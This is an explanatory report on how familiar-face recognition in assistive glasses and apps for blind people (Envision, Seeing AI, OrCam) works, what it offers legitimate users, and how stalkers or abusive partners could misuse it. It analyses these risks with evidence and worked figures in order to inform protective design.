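# Misuse of familiar-face recognition in assistive glasses and apps for stalking, and designs that resist it

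## How an assistive device learns a face and announces a name

Some apps and wearable cameras for blind and low-vision people offer familiar-face recognition. The user photographs a relative, friend or colleague and attaches a name to the pictures. When that person later comes into the camera's view, the device speaks the name. Products with this function include the Envision app and glasses, from a Dutch company; Seeing AI, a free phone app from Microsoft; and OrCam MyEye, a small camera that attaches to eyeglasses with a magnet. Because the user chooses which faces to store, someone could misuse the function by storing the face of a former partner or a stranger and hearing the same kind of announcement when that person walks by.

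Enrollment means storing a person's face under a name so that a device can recognize that person later. The user wears the glasses or holds the phone and hears the names. An enrolled person is someone whose face the device has stored, with or without their knowledge, and a bystander is anyone in the camera's view, enrolled or not. The gallery is the set of all enrolled faces. A device that works from a gallery can name only people its user has enrolled. Face search, by contrast, looks up an unknown face in a large collection of web pictures and can return the name of someone the user has never met.

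### From a camera image to a spoken name

Envision's and OrCam's help pages cover buttons and voice commands but not how the devices recognize a face. The steps below therefore describe face recognition in general, and a particular product may differ in detail.

The software first looks for faces in an image, a step called face detection. Microsoft's *Group photos by faces*, a support page for the company's photo software, distinguishes this from face recognition. Detection tells faces apart from other objects in an image, while recognition groups similar faces across several pictures. Detection needs no gallery of stored faces, and it is enough for a device to beep or report that one person is standing to the left.

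Next, the software crops the picture to the face and usually rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes sit in about the same place in every image. Cropping removes most of the background and clothing.

A recognition model then turns the crop into a face template, a list of numbers that commonly runs to a hundred or more. The model is trained on pictures of many people to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of two different people. No single number in the list corresponds to an easily interpreted measurement, such as the width of a nose. Meta, which compares face templates to find scam advertisements that use the faces of public figures, calls a template an "embedding" and describes it as "a numerical value representing the visual characteristics of a face".

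The model has already learned how to compare faces in general, so it does not need retraining for each new person. To enroll someone, the system computes templates from a handful of pictures and stores them under a name, so a user can finish in about a minute. Words like "teach" and "learn" in the product menus refer to this process.

When a face later comes into view, the device computes a new template and gives it a similarity score against every template in the gallery. It checks the highest score against the match threshold, the similarity above which it treats two templates as the same person. If the score passes, the device announces the name linked to the matching template. Otherwise, it treats the face as unknown and either stays silent or gives a general description.

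### A worked example with three-number templates

Three numbers per template are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a gallery holds Anna (2, 1, 2), Ben (1, 2, 2) and Clara (2, −2, 1). A common measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which treats each template as an arrow and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

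The length of a template is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Two templates that point in the same direction have a score of 1, and two at a right angle have a score of 0.

Anna walks up to the user in daylight, and the model computes (7, 4, 4) from the camera picture. When the device compares this with her stored template, the numerator of the formula is 7×2 + 4×1 + 4×2 = 26. The lengths are 9 and 3, so the score is 26 ÷ 27, or about 0.963. The same calculation gives 0.852 for Ben and 0.370 for Clara. Anna's score is the highest, so the device will say her name if the threshold is below 0.963.

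Now add two harder cases: Anna again, with her head turned in a dim hallway, and a stranger who happens to look like Ben.

| Face in view | New template | Score for Anna | Score for Ben | Score for Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna in daylight | (7, 4, 4) | 0.963 | 0.852 | 0.370 |
| Anna in the hallway | (6, 3, 2) | 0.905 | 0.762 | 0.381 |
| Stranger resembling Ben | (1, 4, 8) | 0.815 | 0.926 | 0.074 |

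With a threshold of 0.90, the device names Anna correctly both times, but it also says "Ben" when the stranger appears. Mistaking one person for another is called a false match. Raising the threshold to 0.94 removes the false match, because the stranger's score of 0.926 no longer passes. However, the device then fails to name Anna when she stands in the hallway, because her score there is 0.905. Failing to name an enrolled person who is in view is called a missed match.

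At a compromise threshold of 0.92, the device makes both errors. No threshold handles all three faces correctly, because the stranger is closer to Ben's template than Anna in the hallway is to her own. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and only better pictures or a better model can reduce both. Each template added to the gallery also gives a stranger one more chance to score above the threshold.

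When the device makes a false match, it speaks the wrong name, which sounds exactly like a correct match. After a missed match, the user hears nothing, or hears that someone unknown is there, and cannot tell whether the friend is absent or the camera had a poor view. If the user is looking for a former partner, a false match identifies an uninvolved bystander as that person. Outsiders cannot easily judge how often either error happens, because Envision's and OrCam's help pages give no match threshold or error rates. The pages also describe no user control for making matching stricter.

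### How Envision enrolls a face

Users of the Envision app add a face through a menu item called Teach a Face. According to Envision, it opens the camera, and the user takes five pictures of "the person in front of you" from different angles and distances, enters a name and saves. The app keeps a list of everyone the user has added.

Recognition happens in a separate function, Find People. According to Envision, Find People on the glasses scans a video feed, beeps when it detects a person and gives the person's direction as a clock position, such as 9 o'clock or 2 o'clock. It then announces the name if the user has enrolled that person. Envision recommends the function for finding friends, family or colleagues in public places. Users enroll people on the phone. Dixon, in *Envision Glasses*, a review of software version 1.8.1 for the American Foundation for the Blind, found that choosing Teach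 Faces on the glasses sends a notification to the phone.

Envision's instructions neither describe nor rule out enrolling someone from a stored photo. The only documented method uses the camera. The app has an Import File function, but the help page lists it beside text scanning and does not connect it with faces.

It is also unclear where the face data are stored. A low-vision blogger's guide, *Using the Envision App with Low Vision*, says they stay on the user's own device, so if one user enrolls a professor, a friend's copy of the app will not recognize the professor. Envision's help pages on teaching faces and finding people do not confirm this. The claim is harder to assess because most functions of the glasses needed an internet connection when Dixon reviewed them. If a user enrolls a face on the phone and then hears the name through the glasses, data must also pass between the two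 devices, either directly or through a server, and the help pages do not explain which.

Envision's founders announced on October 5, in *All we had, as far as we could* (2026), that active development of the product will stop on December 31, 2026 unless they find a partner. The National's *Envision to end operations and stop product development* (2026) gives the price of the glasses as $1,899 to $3,499, and Envision's website still had a link for buying them on the day of the announcement. The site was also taking orders for the newer Ally Solos glasses, which can "recognize faces", according to *Envision Unveils Pre-Order For New Ally Solos Glasses*, an article from Double Tap, a podcast on technology for blind people.

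If Envision finds no partner, it plans to release a final free version of the app, with as many features as possible running offline, and then stop updating it. The founders have promised details for each platform later but have not yet listed which features that version will include, so people outside the company can't tell whether face recognition will be one of them. If it is, the protections in that version will be permanent.

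### How Seeing AI enrolls a face

In a tutorial for Lighthouse Guild, an organization for people with vision loss, James Fala shows how to add a face to the Seeing AI app. He opens the Person channel, presses a plus button, photographs the person three times and enters a name. He recommends good light and a short distance. When he points the phone at a colleague already in the app's gallery, the app says the colleague's name. For someone not in the gallery, it says "One face, near center, five feet away."

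The app also describes people it cannot name, including bystanders, because descriptions don't require enrollment. After Fala takes a picture of the colleague, the app announces an estimated age of 32, brown hair, a beard and a neutral expression.

Fala's directions may not match the current screens. AppleVis' *Seeing AI*, an app directory entry for blind users of Apple products, includes a comment from the site's editorial team that Microsoft overhauled the interface in February 2025. The entry, for version 5.5.1, still lists a function that saves people's faces. Version 3.0 added enrollment from the main screen in March 2019.

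Seeing AI is easy to obtain, but Microsoft's descriptions of it leave the questions that matter most for misuse unanswered. The App Store text lists a feature that "Saves people's faces so you can recognize them" but doesn't explain where the app saves them. The product's home page, which offers the app free for Apple and Android phones, doesn't mention faces. AppleVis notes that Seeing AI can describe photos already on the phone, but neither the App Store text nor Fala's tutorial makes clear whether a user can enroll a person from such a photo.

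### How OrCam MyEye enrolls a face

OrCam's procedure requires the most from the person being enrolled. OrCam's instructions tell the user to stand about one meter away, aim the camera at the person's face and hold a finger on the touch bar for 15 to 30 seconds while the person speaks, turns or tilts their head, and makes a few expressions. If the person wears glasses, OrCam recommends taking pictures with the glasses on and off. The user then says the person's name aloud, and the device plays back this recording each time it recognizes them. A shorter voice-command procedure takes only a few pictures.

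The device accepts one face at a time and cancels the session if it keeps detecting others. The gallery holds up to 100 people, a figure that OrCam's *Face Recognition Video Tutorial for MyEye Pro* also gives. The user can later delete an entry, rename it or take a new picture, according to OrCam's guide to editing learned faces.

OrCam offers three recognition modes:

- In manual mode, the user touches the bar once, and the device names an enrolled person or reports an unknown one.
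- In automatic mode, the device watches continuously and announces enrolled people only.
- In fully automatic mode, it also announces unknown people in broad categories such as a child, a young woman or a man.

The user also sets how long the device waits before it announces the same person again, from 5 seconds to 10 minutes. Someone with bad intentions must already suspect that a person is there to use manual mode, but the automatic modes can alert them without that suspicion. With a short repeat interval, the device keeps telling them that the person is still in view.

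OrCam's instructions, like Envision's, describe enrollment through the camera and do not mention importing photos. They also do not cover storage. RNIB, the British charity for blind people, sells the device and says in *OrCam MyEye Pro* that the device needs neither a smartphone nor Wi-Fi. Enrolled faces are therefore probably stored on the device, though copies could also exist elsewhere.

OrCam's MyEye still appears to be for sale, although Double Tap's *Orcam Changes Direction & More AppleVis Reaction* reported that the company was moving from visual aids to hearing devices and that the MyEye Pro would end. In August 2026, OrCam's home page, *Empowering Accessibility with AI*, still listed the MyEye 2 Pro and MyEye 3 Pro and promised continued manufacturing and support. The newer model keeps face recognition, according to release notes from OrCam (2024). RNIB had the MyEye Pro in stock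 at £3,700 in June 2026.

### What enrollment does not check

In each of these procedures, the user alone supplies the name, and no step checks it against a document, an account or anything else the enrolled person controls. Envision and OrCam write their instructions for users adding friends, family and co-workers, but the software does not check the relationship. It computes a former partner's template the same way as a sister's, and the match threshold is only a cut-off for facial similarity.

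The procedures also do not establish that the person agreed. Someone who talks and turns their head for half a minute in front of an OrCam has plainly noticed something, and most people would ask what it was for, but they may still not know that the device will keep their face or announce them in a crowd a year later. OrCam says the head movements help the device recognize the person from different angles. It does not present them as a request for consent or as a liveness check (a test of whether the camera sees a real face). Envision takes five pictures and Seeing AI takes three, which requires less from the person in front of the camera, and the instructions include no step where that person confirms anything.

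Google's *Learn about familiar face detection*, a help page for its home security cameras, tells owners to check local privacy laws before saving face data and to get the person's permission where the law requires it. The notice leaves compliance to the owner. Envision's and OrCam's instructions for adding a face contain no such notice.

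## What recognizing familiar faces is worth to blind people

Any check on whom a user may enroll will also affect people who use face recognition as its makers intended. How much they would lose depends on how it helps them, and most of the evidence on that comes from small studies of prototypes that are now several years old.

### A corridor test with smart glasses

Lee, Sato and colleagues (2021), in *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera*, tested camera glasses with ten blind people, nine of them totally blind. The glasses sent one picture per second to a server, which checked it for a face and returned a spoken report of where the person was, how far away, and whether they were looking at the wearer. Each participant walked down a 20-meter corridor eight times while one sighted person came the other way. If the glasses reported someone, the participant was supposed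 to ask that person for the number of a nearby office. Four of the eight passersby were strangers, and the other four were members of the research lab, whom the system could also name.

The researchers had trained the system on 144 photos of five lab members, to imitate glasses that already held the faces of the wearer's friends. The participants did not enroll anyone themselves. They heard the glasses name people they had just met, so their comments about their own friends and relatives are predictions.

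One woman looked forward to greeting friends and family by name before they spoke. A man wanted to find a particular person in a group. Another woman said she would build a collection of pictures "if my friends wanted to". She imagined blind people at a convention exchanging photos so that everyone could tell who was in the room. In her version, people agree before they are enrolled, and many of them also use the technology.

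Seven of the ten participants felt confident about the names the glasses gave because they could compare them with the person's voice. But they can't do that until the person speaks, and by then a listener who knows the voice no longer needs the device. Seven participants also said they had no sure way to notice errors in what the glasses reported.

When the system reported a person, someone was always there, but it detected a person in only about a third of the frames that contained one. Most of the people it missed were more than 16 feet away. Delays also caused problems. One man's glasses still placed a person in front of him after he had heard that person walk away. The study measured errors in presence, position, distance and head direction, but not in names, so it can't show how often the system would give a wearer the wrong name.

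### A week with a face recognition app

In *A Face Recognition Application for People with Visual Impairments* (2018), Zhao, Wu and colleagues first interviewed eight legally blind people about social occasions. All eight said they had a right to know who was around them, because sighted people always know. They cared more about knowing a person's identity than their location, appearance or facial expression.

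To find people they knew, they already walked around until they heard a familiar voice, called out to ask who was there, or phoned. Calling out is unsuitable in a library and does not work in a loud restaurant. One woman had arranged to meet her husband, who is also blind, inside the front door of a mall. They came in from different sides, and neither knew the other was there until a stranger told her that a blind man was standing about ten feet away.

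The researchers then built Accessibility Bot, a prototype inside Facebook's Messenger app. The user pointed a phone, heard how many faces were in view, and double-tapped to send the picture to a server. The server compared the faces with tagged photos of up to 200 of the user's closest Facebook friends, leaving out anyone who had switched off Facebook's tag suggestions. Unlike OrCam and Seeing AI, the prototype did not require users to photograph their friends first.

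Six legally blind people, one of whom had also taken part in the interviews, kept the bot for seven days. All six used it at home with family, five at a small gathering of friends and three at a work event. Those counts are weak evidence of demand, since the researchers asked participants to use the bot on at least four days and paid $100 in gift cards for each day of the study.

The two participants with very little remaining sight rated the bot very helpful, and the two with somewhat more sight rated it a little to somewhat helpful. The two who were totally blind had the most to gain from hearing a name, but they struggled to aim the phone and mostly got no help from the bot, though one gave it better ratings on her last two uses. Glasses make aiming easier because the camera follows the wearer's head.

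Accuracy was the other disappointment. Facebook's model scored above 97% on a standard set of Flickr photos, but participants' estimates of the bot's accuracy during the week averaged 63% and ranged from 20% to 90%. The researchers could not calculate a true error rate because they did not collect participants' photos, to protect the privacy of the people in them. Participants described dim light, cut-off faces and friends who no longer looked like their profile pictures. One woman stopped trusting the bot and went back to asking sighted people. A man said that even uncertain information was useful.

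Participants liked how many people face recognition could identify. One had far more Facebook friends than she could recognize by voice. Another wanted it to cover even more people, because some of those she met regularly were not on Facebook or not connected to her there.

All six participants would have preferred continuous recognition to the double tap. The researchers had required the tap to reassure bystanders that recognition would happen only on purpose, but it added a delay and sometimes shook the phone enough to blur the picture. This is early evidence that protecting bystanders can make recognition less useful to blind people.

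One participant objected to using the bot in public because he thought that scanning a room with a camera would make people uncomfortable and could make disabled people "look like a creep". Most of the others found it acceptable and said that friends and relatives supported them. Three of the study's four authors had a Facebook affiliation, so some caution about the favorable findings is reasonable, although they reported the failures at length.

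### How strong the demand is, and how recent the evidence

*Is Someone There?* (Branham, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 58 blind and low-vision people. When asked whom they would use face recognition to identify, respondents mentioned family 29 times, friends 28 times, professional contacts 25 times and strangers only four times. A private gallery can cover most of these people, so the survey gives little support to face search.

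Strangers came up much more often in answers to the survey question about useful situations. Thirty-six answers were about noticing that someone was present, such as a silent person in an elevator, and face detection is enough for that. Thirty-five were about looking for someone, often to ask for help. However, the survey opened with an introduction to face recognition, so its results can't show how many respondents would have thought of the function unprompted.

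Gamage, Do and colleagues (2023), in *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?*, asked 24 blind and low-vision people to name the five tasks they most wanted a smart device to do, before showing them any list. Fifteen people named reading text, the most common answer. Identifying people was also among the answers. One participant described ideal glasses that would pick up the names of people the wearer talked to and announce them later. Such glasses would enroll people without any deliberate act by the user, which goes well beyond how Envision, Seeing AI and OrCam enroll them.

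Work from the past two years adds less than readers might expect. *Smart Glasses for CVI* (Gamage, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) describes eight months of designing aids with two women who have cerebral visual impairment, a condition in which the brain has trouble processing what the eyes deliver. People with it can struggle to recognize faces even when they can see them. One of the women, Nicola, recorded several failures to find or recognize people in a four-day diary, and she chose recognizing people as one of four problems to work on. The team tried visual aids, including name tags, on an Apple Vision Pro headset and concluded that smart glasses could help. But both women are also authors of the paper, and visible name tags don't help people who need to hear the name.

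*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses research, lists person recognition among the uses of camera glasses for blind people. Another survey, *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), describes trials with blind people that include answering questions about a scene, filling in paper forms and collecting parcels from lockers. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues knew of no published usability study of OrCam or Seeing AI. Current recognition models may well make fewer mistakes than the 2018 bot did, but the evidence for the function's value still comes mostly from what people said about older prototypes. They clearly valued it, though unevenly, and mainly for recognizing friends, relatives and colleagues.

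### The argument from equal access

One of Zhao's participants defended the bot with a question: "You're sighted, you can see and tell who I am, then why can't I?" Findlater, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Issues in AI Systems that Augment Sensory Abilities*, call this an equal access argument. Applied to familiar-face recognition, it has three premises:

1. Sighted people recognize their acquaintances without asking permission.
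2. Blind people are owed the same information.
3. A gallery that the user has taught gives them that information and no more.

If all three hold, blind people may enroll their acquaintances without asking them.

Sighted people recognize their friends without asking permission, but they cannot choose not to, so they have nothing to ask permission for. Enrolling a face in glasses or an app is deliberate, and the user could usually ask first. Sighted people's habits therefore show that recognition itself needs no permission, but they do not settle whether storing a face does.

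A blind person who relies on friends to say their names learns who is in the room only when other people choose to speak, and Zhao's interviewees objected to that dependence. The second premise therefore holds even though many friends do say their names when they come up. The argument also depends only on the claim that nobody should stop blind people from getting, by their own means, what sighted people get by looking, rather than on the stronger claim that they are "owed" it.

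The third premise is the weak one. Although a gallery misses some people and offers a name without most of the surrounding scene, it gives more than sight does in three ways that matter for misuse.

OrCam's automatic mode could let someone wait for hours for one particular person without effort, which sight alone does not allow. A sighted man who wants to catch his former partner leaving work has to keep watching the door, and his attention will wander. With automatic mode, he could look at his phone until he heard her name, as long as the camera faced the right way. Yet all six of Zhao's participants also preferred continuous recognition to the double tap, which was slow and awkward. Continuous recognition is also closer to sight, since sighted people notice a friend without first deciding to look.

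A device also keeps face templates. Unlike a sighted person's memory of a face, a template stays the same until someone deletes it, and anyone with access to the file can copy it. But a user can delete a template when a friend asks, which isn't possible with a memory. How much longer a gallery lasts than human memory, and how much easier it is to copy, depends on where the maker stores it and for how long.

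Finally, a device can recognize someone the user has never met, if it accepts an existing picture for enrollment. Findlater and colleagues ask whether an app should name only people the user knows well, or also distant acquaintances, online friends, celebrities and strangers. Limiting it to people the user has met in person would rule out help with first meetings. One of Zhao's interviewees wanted to spot the president of a charity at an event and introduce herself, and one of Nicola's diary entries in the 2025 study by Gamage and colleagues was about meeting someone for the first time at an unfamiliar place. Sighted people handle both situations with a photo from a website. Enrolling a person one has never met is therefore not abusive in itself, but the equal-access argument as it stands doesn't cover it, because the first premise is only about acquaintances. The argument also doesn't cover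 three requests in Branham and colleagues' survey for the criminal records of people nearby, since nobody can learn those by looking.

A more accurate third premise would be that a taught gallery gives blind people the information sighted people have, but also lets them watch people and store information in ways sighted people can't. With this premise, the argument supports less, but it still firmly supports letting blind people hear a friend's name when the friend is there, and anyone who would take that away would have to justify doing so. It doesn't support the additional abilities, so a protection that removed only those would preserve equal access. It also doesn't justify stalking, because a sighted person who can see a former partner has no right to follow her.

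### Four legitimate users

Whether a protection removes only the additional powers depends on who is using the device. The four people below are invented examples. Published studies document parts of their situations, but no single study describes any of them in full.

A blind teacher with five classes of 28 pupils would have 140 faces to recognize, more than OrCam's gallery can hold. She would want to know who has come to her desk without speaking and who is sitting in the back row. The nearest documented case is PeopleLens, a head-worn system that researchers developed with one blind child at school, partly to identify classmates. Gamage and colleagues cite it as a model of designing with a user. The teacher's needs are larger because she would have to enroll many pupils in a short time every autumn, and their parents may expect a say.

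Suppose a blind man's sister and her family are coming to visit from another continent. He would like to hear his nieces' names when they walk out of the arrivals hall, but he has not been with them in person since they were small, and he has only the pictures his sister sends. Accessibility Bot would have suited him because it used photos already on Facebook, although old pictures could cause the mismatches that Zhao's participants noticed. The family could easily give consent by replying to a message.

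A woman who is totally blind, lives alone and has a tremor cannot aim a camera. Her glasses can recognize an enrolled person without much effort from her, but enrolling someone new takes several sharp, well-framed pictures. These are hard for her to take, as they were for the two totally blind people in Zhao's study. She needs either someone's help or pictures that other people have already taken. If someone helps her, that person learns whom she wants to recognize.

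A blind woman has left an abusive partner and wants a warning if he is near. She would enroll his face from an old photo, without his knowledge, and leave recognition running whenever she goes out.

The survivor's case is the least documented and matters most for judging protections. All ten blind people whom Branham and colleagues interviewed described other people threatening their safety, and several described silent strangers whose intentions they could not judge. These accounts are mainly about strangers rather than known abusers. *Methods and Tools for Decreasing Vulnerability to Physical and Sexual Assault*, an article of safety advice for blind travelers, leaves out attacks by family members and acquaintances on the grounds that those dangers need a separate discussion.

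If a blind woman enrolls an abusive former partner's face so that she can avoid him, her enrollment would look the same to the software as a stalker's. Both users secretly store a former partner's face and want an alert when that person appears, but she uses the alert to leave, while the stalker uses it to approach. Notifying people when their face is enrolled could protect a stalker's target, but in her case it would tell the abuser that she is watching for him.

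The benefit to her is also less certain than it sounds. A false match could send her home in fear of an uninvolved man. A missed match is worse, because she would hear nothing and might think she was safe.

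## What counts as abuse of face enrollment

A user abuses face enrollment by enrolling a person, or keeping them enrolled, in order to find, follow, confront or monitor them against their will. Monitoring here means keeping track of where people go or whom they meet. The definition has to be based on the user's purpose because the software handles a survivor's enrollment of her abuser the same way as a stalker's enrollment of a victim. A survivor who enrolls her abuser so that she can leave the street when she hears his name is not abusing enrollment, even though he never agreed to it.

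Whether a person consented to being enrolled doesn't determine whether abuse has occurred. An uncle who enrolls his nieces from his sister's pictures without asking has been careless with their privacy, but he isn't stalking them. A wife may happily pose for her husband's glasses, and he may use the same face template to look for her after she leaves him. His abuse begins after the enrollment, which is why the definition includes keeping a person enrolled.

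The target, the person the abuser wants to find or watch, can also be someone other than the person enrolled. A man who enrolls his wife's friends to learn who visits her is mainly monitoring his wife, though he is monitoring the friends too.

A device cannot detect why a user enrolls a face. A designer can make enrollment depend on where the picture came from, how many faces are already in the gallery, or whether the person being enrolled answered a message, but each of these is only loosely connected to the user's intent. Courts applying stalking laws can consider intent and conduct directly, but usually only after the harm has begun.

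### Face search, covert filming and location trackers

Abuse of enrollment is easy to confuse with other misuses of cameras and tracking devices, and a protection against one often does nothing to prevent the others.

The best-known demonstration of face search through glasses is I-XRAY, which two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built in 2024 with Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reported that it used a stranger's face to find a name, a phone number and a home address. MacRumors' *Students Add Facial Recognition to Meta Smart Glasses to Identify Strangers* reported that the glasses streamed video to a program that picked out faces and searched the web for other pictures of the same person. The students found PimEyes, a public face search engine, the most effective tool for this. A language model then gathered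 personal details from web pages and public records, and the results reached a phone within a couple of minutes.

The students, Nguyen and Ardayfio, used PimEyes to identify dozens of people at Harvard who never noticed. WBUR (2025) reported that a young man greeted Kashif Hoda at Harvard Square, where Hoda was boarding a train, as if he knew Hoda's work, and that Hoda learned how the man had identified him only a month later, from a viral video. The students said they wanted to raise awareness and had no plans to release the code. PimEyes called the report surprising and said its search engine is "not designed to identify individuals, either directly or indirectly".

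I-XRAY took an unknown face and found the person's name. With a gallery, the abuser has already chosen the person and entered her name, and the device alerts him when she is in view. It does not give him her address. A ban on face search would therefore not prevent enrollment abuse, nor would a limit on enrollment have stopped I-XRAY. Meta has considered a feature called NameTag that would make this distinction less clear because, according to The Independent's *Meta's plans for AI facial recognition smart glasses*, it could name people the wearer never enrolled.

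Covert filming does not require face recognition. In August, the University of Sydney's *Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests* (2026) described men who secretly record women with smart glasses and post the footage. GMX's *Smart glasses give men the opportunity to 'stalk and harass' women* reported that the researchers examined 350 Instagram videos by "pick-up" creators and classed about 60% as showing potential harassment. In South Korea, police are investigating a man who allegedly filmed four women on dates, according to The Straits Times' *Man under investigation for secretly recording dates with AI smart glasses* (2026). He knew who the women were, so he did not need recognition to identify them. In these cases the harm comes from the recording and from who sees it, whereas a man who uses a gallery of enrolled faces to follow someone may never save a picture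 of her after the first day.

Glasses make both misuses harder to notice. People used to notice a photographer because of the raised phone or camera, as Fortune (2026) points out, but someone wearing glasses can film or run face recognition without raising a device.

An abuser can follow someone across a whole city with a hidden tracker or a location app. But he first has to get at the target's car, bag or phone, and she may find what he put there or receive a warning on her phone about an unknown tracker. A gallery requires no access to her belongings and leaves nothing on her to find, but he learns nothing from it until she comes within view of his camera.

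### Four abusers

A protection that stops one abuser may not stop another. The four abusers described below differ in how they got the face data and in their relationship to the target. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides partner abuse into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart. A household member who watches a partner's visitors fits the first phase, a former partner fits the later two, and a stranger fits none of them.

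Any of the four could be sighted, because anyone with a suitable phone can download Seeing AI. A blind abuser gains more from recognition than a sighted one, since he can't otherwise spot a silent person, but every blind user gains this ability. A comparison with what a sighted abuser can already do by looking helps show what the device adds to abuse in particular.

A former partner who enrolled the target during the relationship has a good template, because she stood in front of his camera in decent light and turned her head when he asked. Passwords are a close parallel. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues spoke with 39 survivors of partner violence and 50 professionals who work with survivors in New York. Of these 89 participants, 28 described victims who had shared passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was still good. A victim can later change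 a password but not her face, and she doesn't control the device that holds the template.

Recognition adds little to this man's eyesight at any one moment, because he can recognize her face better than any model can. It spares him from watching constantly, but he still has to work out which street to wait in. The camera also has to be close to her, as in Lee and colleagues' corridor test, and at that distance they could see each other.

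A former partner who has only old photos, perhaps because he bought the device after she left, lacks that good template. He can easily have such photos, since most couples take ordinary holiday pictures, and at least 28 participants in the study by Freed and colleagues said that abusers had stolen personal content, including intimate images, from victims' devices. Old pictures tend to produce more missed matches, so for a sighted man, recognition based on them is worse than his own memory.

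The photos matter more if the abuser sends someone else. Twelve participants told Freed and colleagues about abusers who recruited other people, often a new girlfriend, to harass a victim on social media. Refuge, a UK domestic abuse charity, describes a survivor it calls Mina, whose abuser hired a private investigator to find her after she fled a second time. A helper who has never met the victim must work from a photo, and most people are much worse at that than at recognizing someone they know. A gallery of the victim's photos would partly make up for the helper's unfamiliarity with her face.

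A stranger who has taken the target's pictures from social media gains the most from recognition. He has never seen her in person and might not recognize her without the device. She doesn't know him either, so she has no reason to be alarmed when he stands nearby. The device works only within camera range, so he also needs to know where she spends her time, but the profile that supplied the pictures may also list her employer or gym.

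A household member who enrolls a partner's friends wants to know who visits when he isn't paying attention, or who a visitor is when the partner won't say. Suspicion of an affair is one likely motive. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) studied five online forums where people discuss how to surveil a partner, three of them in the context of investigating infidelity.

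Camera range hardly limits this man, since the visitors come to him. Glasses or a phone add little if he is sighted, because he can see who is at the table when he is home, and he normally takes the camera with him when he goes out. A fixed home camera with familiar-face detection, such as Google's, would suit him better.

Even without face recognition, abusers already use home devices to monitor victims. For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (2023), Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues interviewed 17 advocates and three survivors about abuse through internet-connected devices. Eleven of the 20 described abusers who spied through cameras, doorbells or baby monitors that the victim knew about. Five described abusers who read the logs of alarms, garage doors or motion-activated lights to learn when the victim came and went. A log can show that a door opened at three in the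 afternoon, and with face recognition it would also show who came in.

A blind household member learns much more from recognition than a sighted one, and his enrollments look ordinary. A blind man who enrolls his wife's friends so that he can greet them is doing what the makers recommend, and the friends may gladly pose for him. The blind abuser is the hardest of the four to tell apart from a legitimate user, because both may have identical galleries of willing people.

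A blind person can also be the target in such a household. Pickering's *When technology hurts* draws on interviews with 15 women with physical disabilities who had used Refuge's technology abuse service. One woman described cameras in every room. A sighted partner with access to a blind woman's phone could see who she knows from her list of enrolled people, without enrolling anyone himself.

### How often an alert would be correct

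An abuser who walks around a city waiting for the device to announce one name will hear many false matches, even if the device is accurate. Suppose the device recognizes the target 90% of the time and falsely matches 1 in 10,000 other people, and that 1 in 10,000 passers-by is the target. These figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of any product.

Among a million passers-by, the target appears 100 times, and the device announces her 90 times. The other 999,900 faces produce about 100 false matches. The user hears her name about 190 times, and 90 of those alerts are correct, or about 47%. In general,

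share of alerts that are correct = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of passers-by who are the target, c is the share of her appearances that the device catches, and f is the false match rate. The result depends heavily on p, the base rate. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 sounds tiny, but the device gets 9,999 chances to make that error for every chance to be right.

The abuser's location affects the base rate far more than any device setting could. The table compares the same device used in different locations.

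| Where the user waits | Share of passers-by who are the target | Correct alerts per million faces | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in a large city | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| A district she often visits | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| The door of her small workplace | 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 99 | 99% |

A gallery is therefore nearly useless for finding someone if the abuser doesn't know where to look, but reliable if he knows roughly where. This limitation helps a survivor who has moved to a town he can't guess, but does much less for one who still has to take the children to the same school.

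A sighted abuser may also tolerate an error rate of one in two, because he can check each alert by looking up. If he passes 2,000 faces a day in the middle setting, he will hear a false alert about every five days and a correct one about as often, so he has to check only about two of every 10,000 faces he passes.

Makers could reduce false alerts with a higher match threshold. If a stricter threshold cut false matches to 1 in 100,000 and caught only 70% of true appearances, the share of correct alerts in the middle setting would rise from 47% to 87.5%. The device would mistake fewer bystanders for the target, but this would do little to protect the target, because the alerts the stalker still received would be more reliable.

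### The danger to people who resemble the target

The calculation treats every bystander as equally likely to cause a false match, but a false match rate is an average over many pairs of faces. A woman of the target's age and face shape will usually be far more likely than average to cause a false match, and a sister may be even more likely. The hundred false alerts in the middle row might therefore come from a handful of women, or even from one who walks the same route to work every morning.

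If the device mistook another woman for the target, it would keep announcing her as the target, and each announcement could strengthen the abuser's belief that he had found the right person. He might follow her home or confront her. She has no history with him and no protection order, and if the product notifies enrolled people, the notice would go to the actual target instead of her.

The danger a false match poses to a lookalike depends on who hears the name. A sighted former partner will probably notice his error once he gets close. A blind one can check by voice, as most of the participants in Lee and colleagues' corridor test did, but he may have to approach the woman and make her speak, which is already a confrontation. The stranger with social-media pictures has no memory of his target's face or voice to compare with hers. A lookalike is in the most danger from him or from a helper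 sent by a former partner.

### What research and case reports show

There is plenty of evidence about how partners misuse ordinary technology, and most of it involves simple methods. Freed and colleagues describe a "UI-bound adversary", someone who does harm through the standard menus of a device or account instead of by breaking into it. They call an app "dual-use" if it has a legitimate main purpose, such as parental control or finding a lost phone, but an abuser can easily use it to spy. They heard 47 accounts of abusers who tracked victims' devices through location services. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) likewise describes most of abusers' tools as requiring little technical skill.

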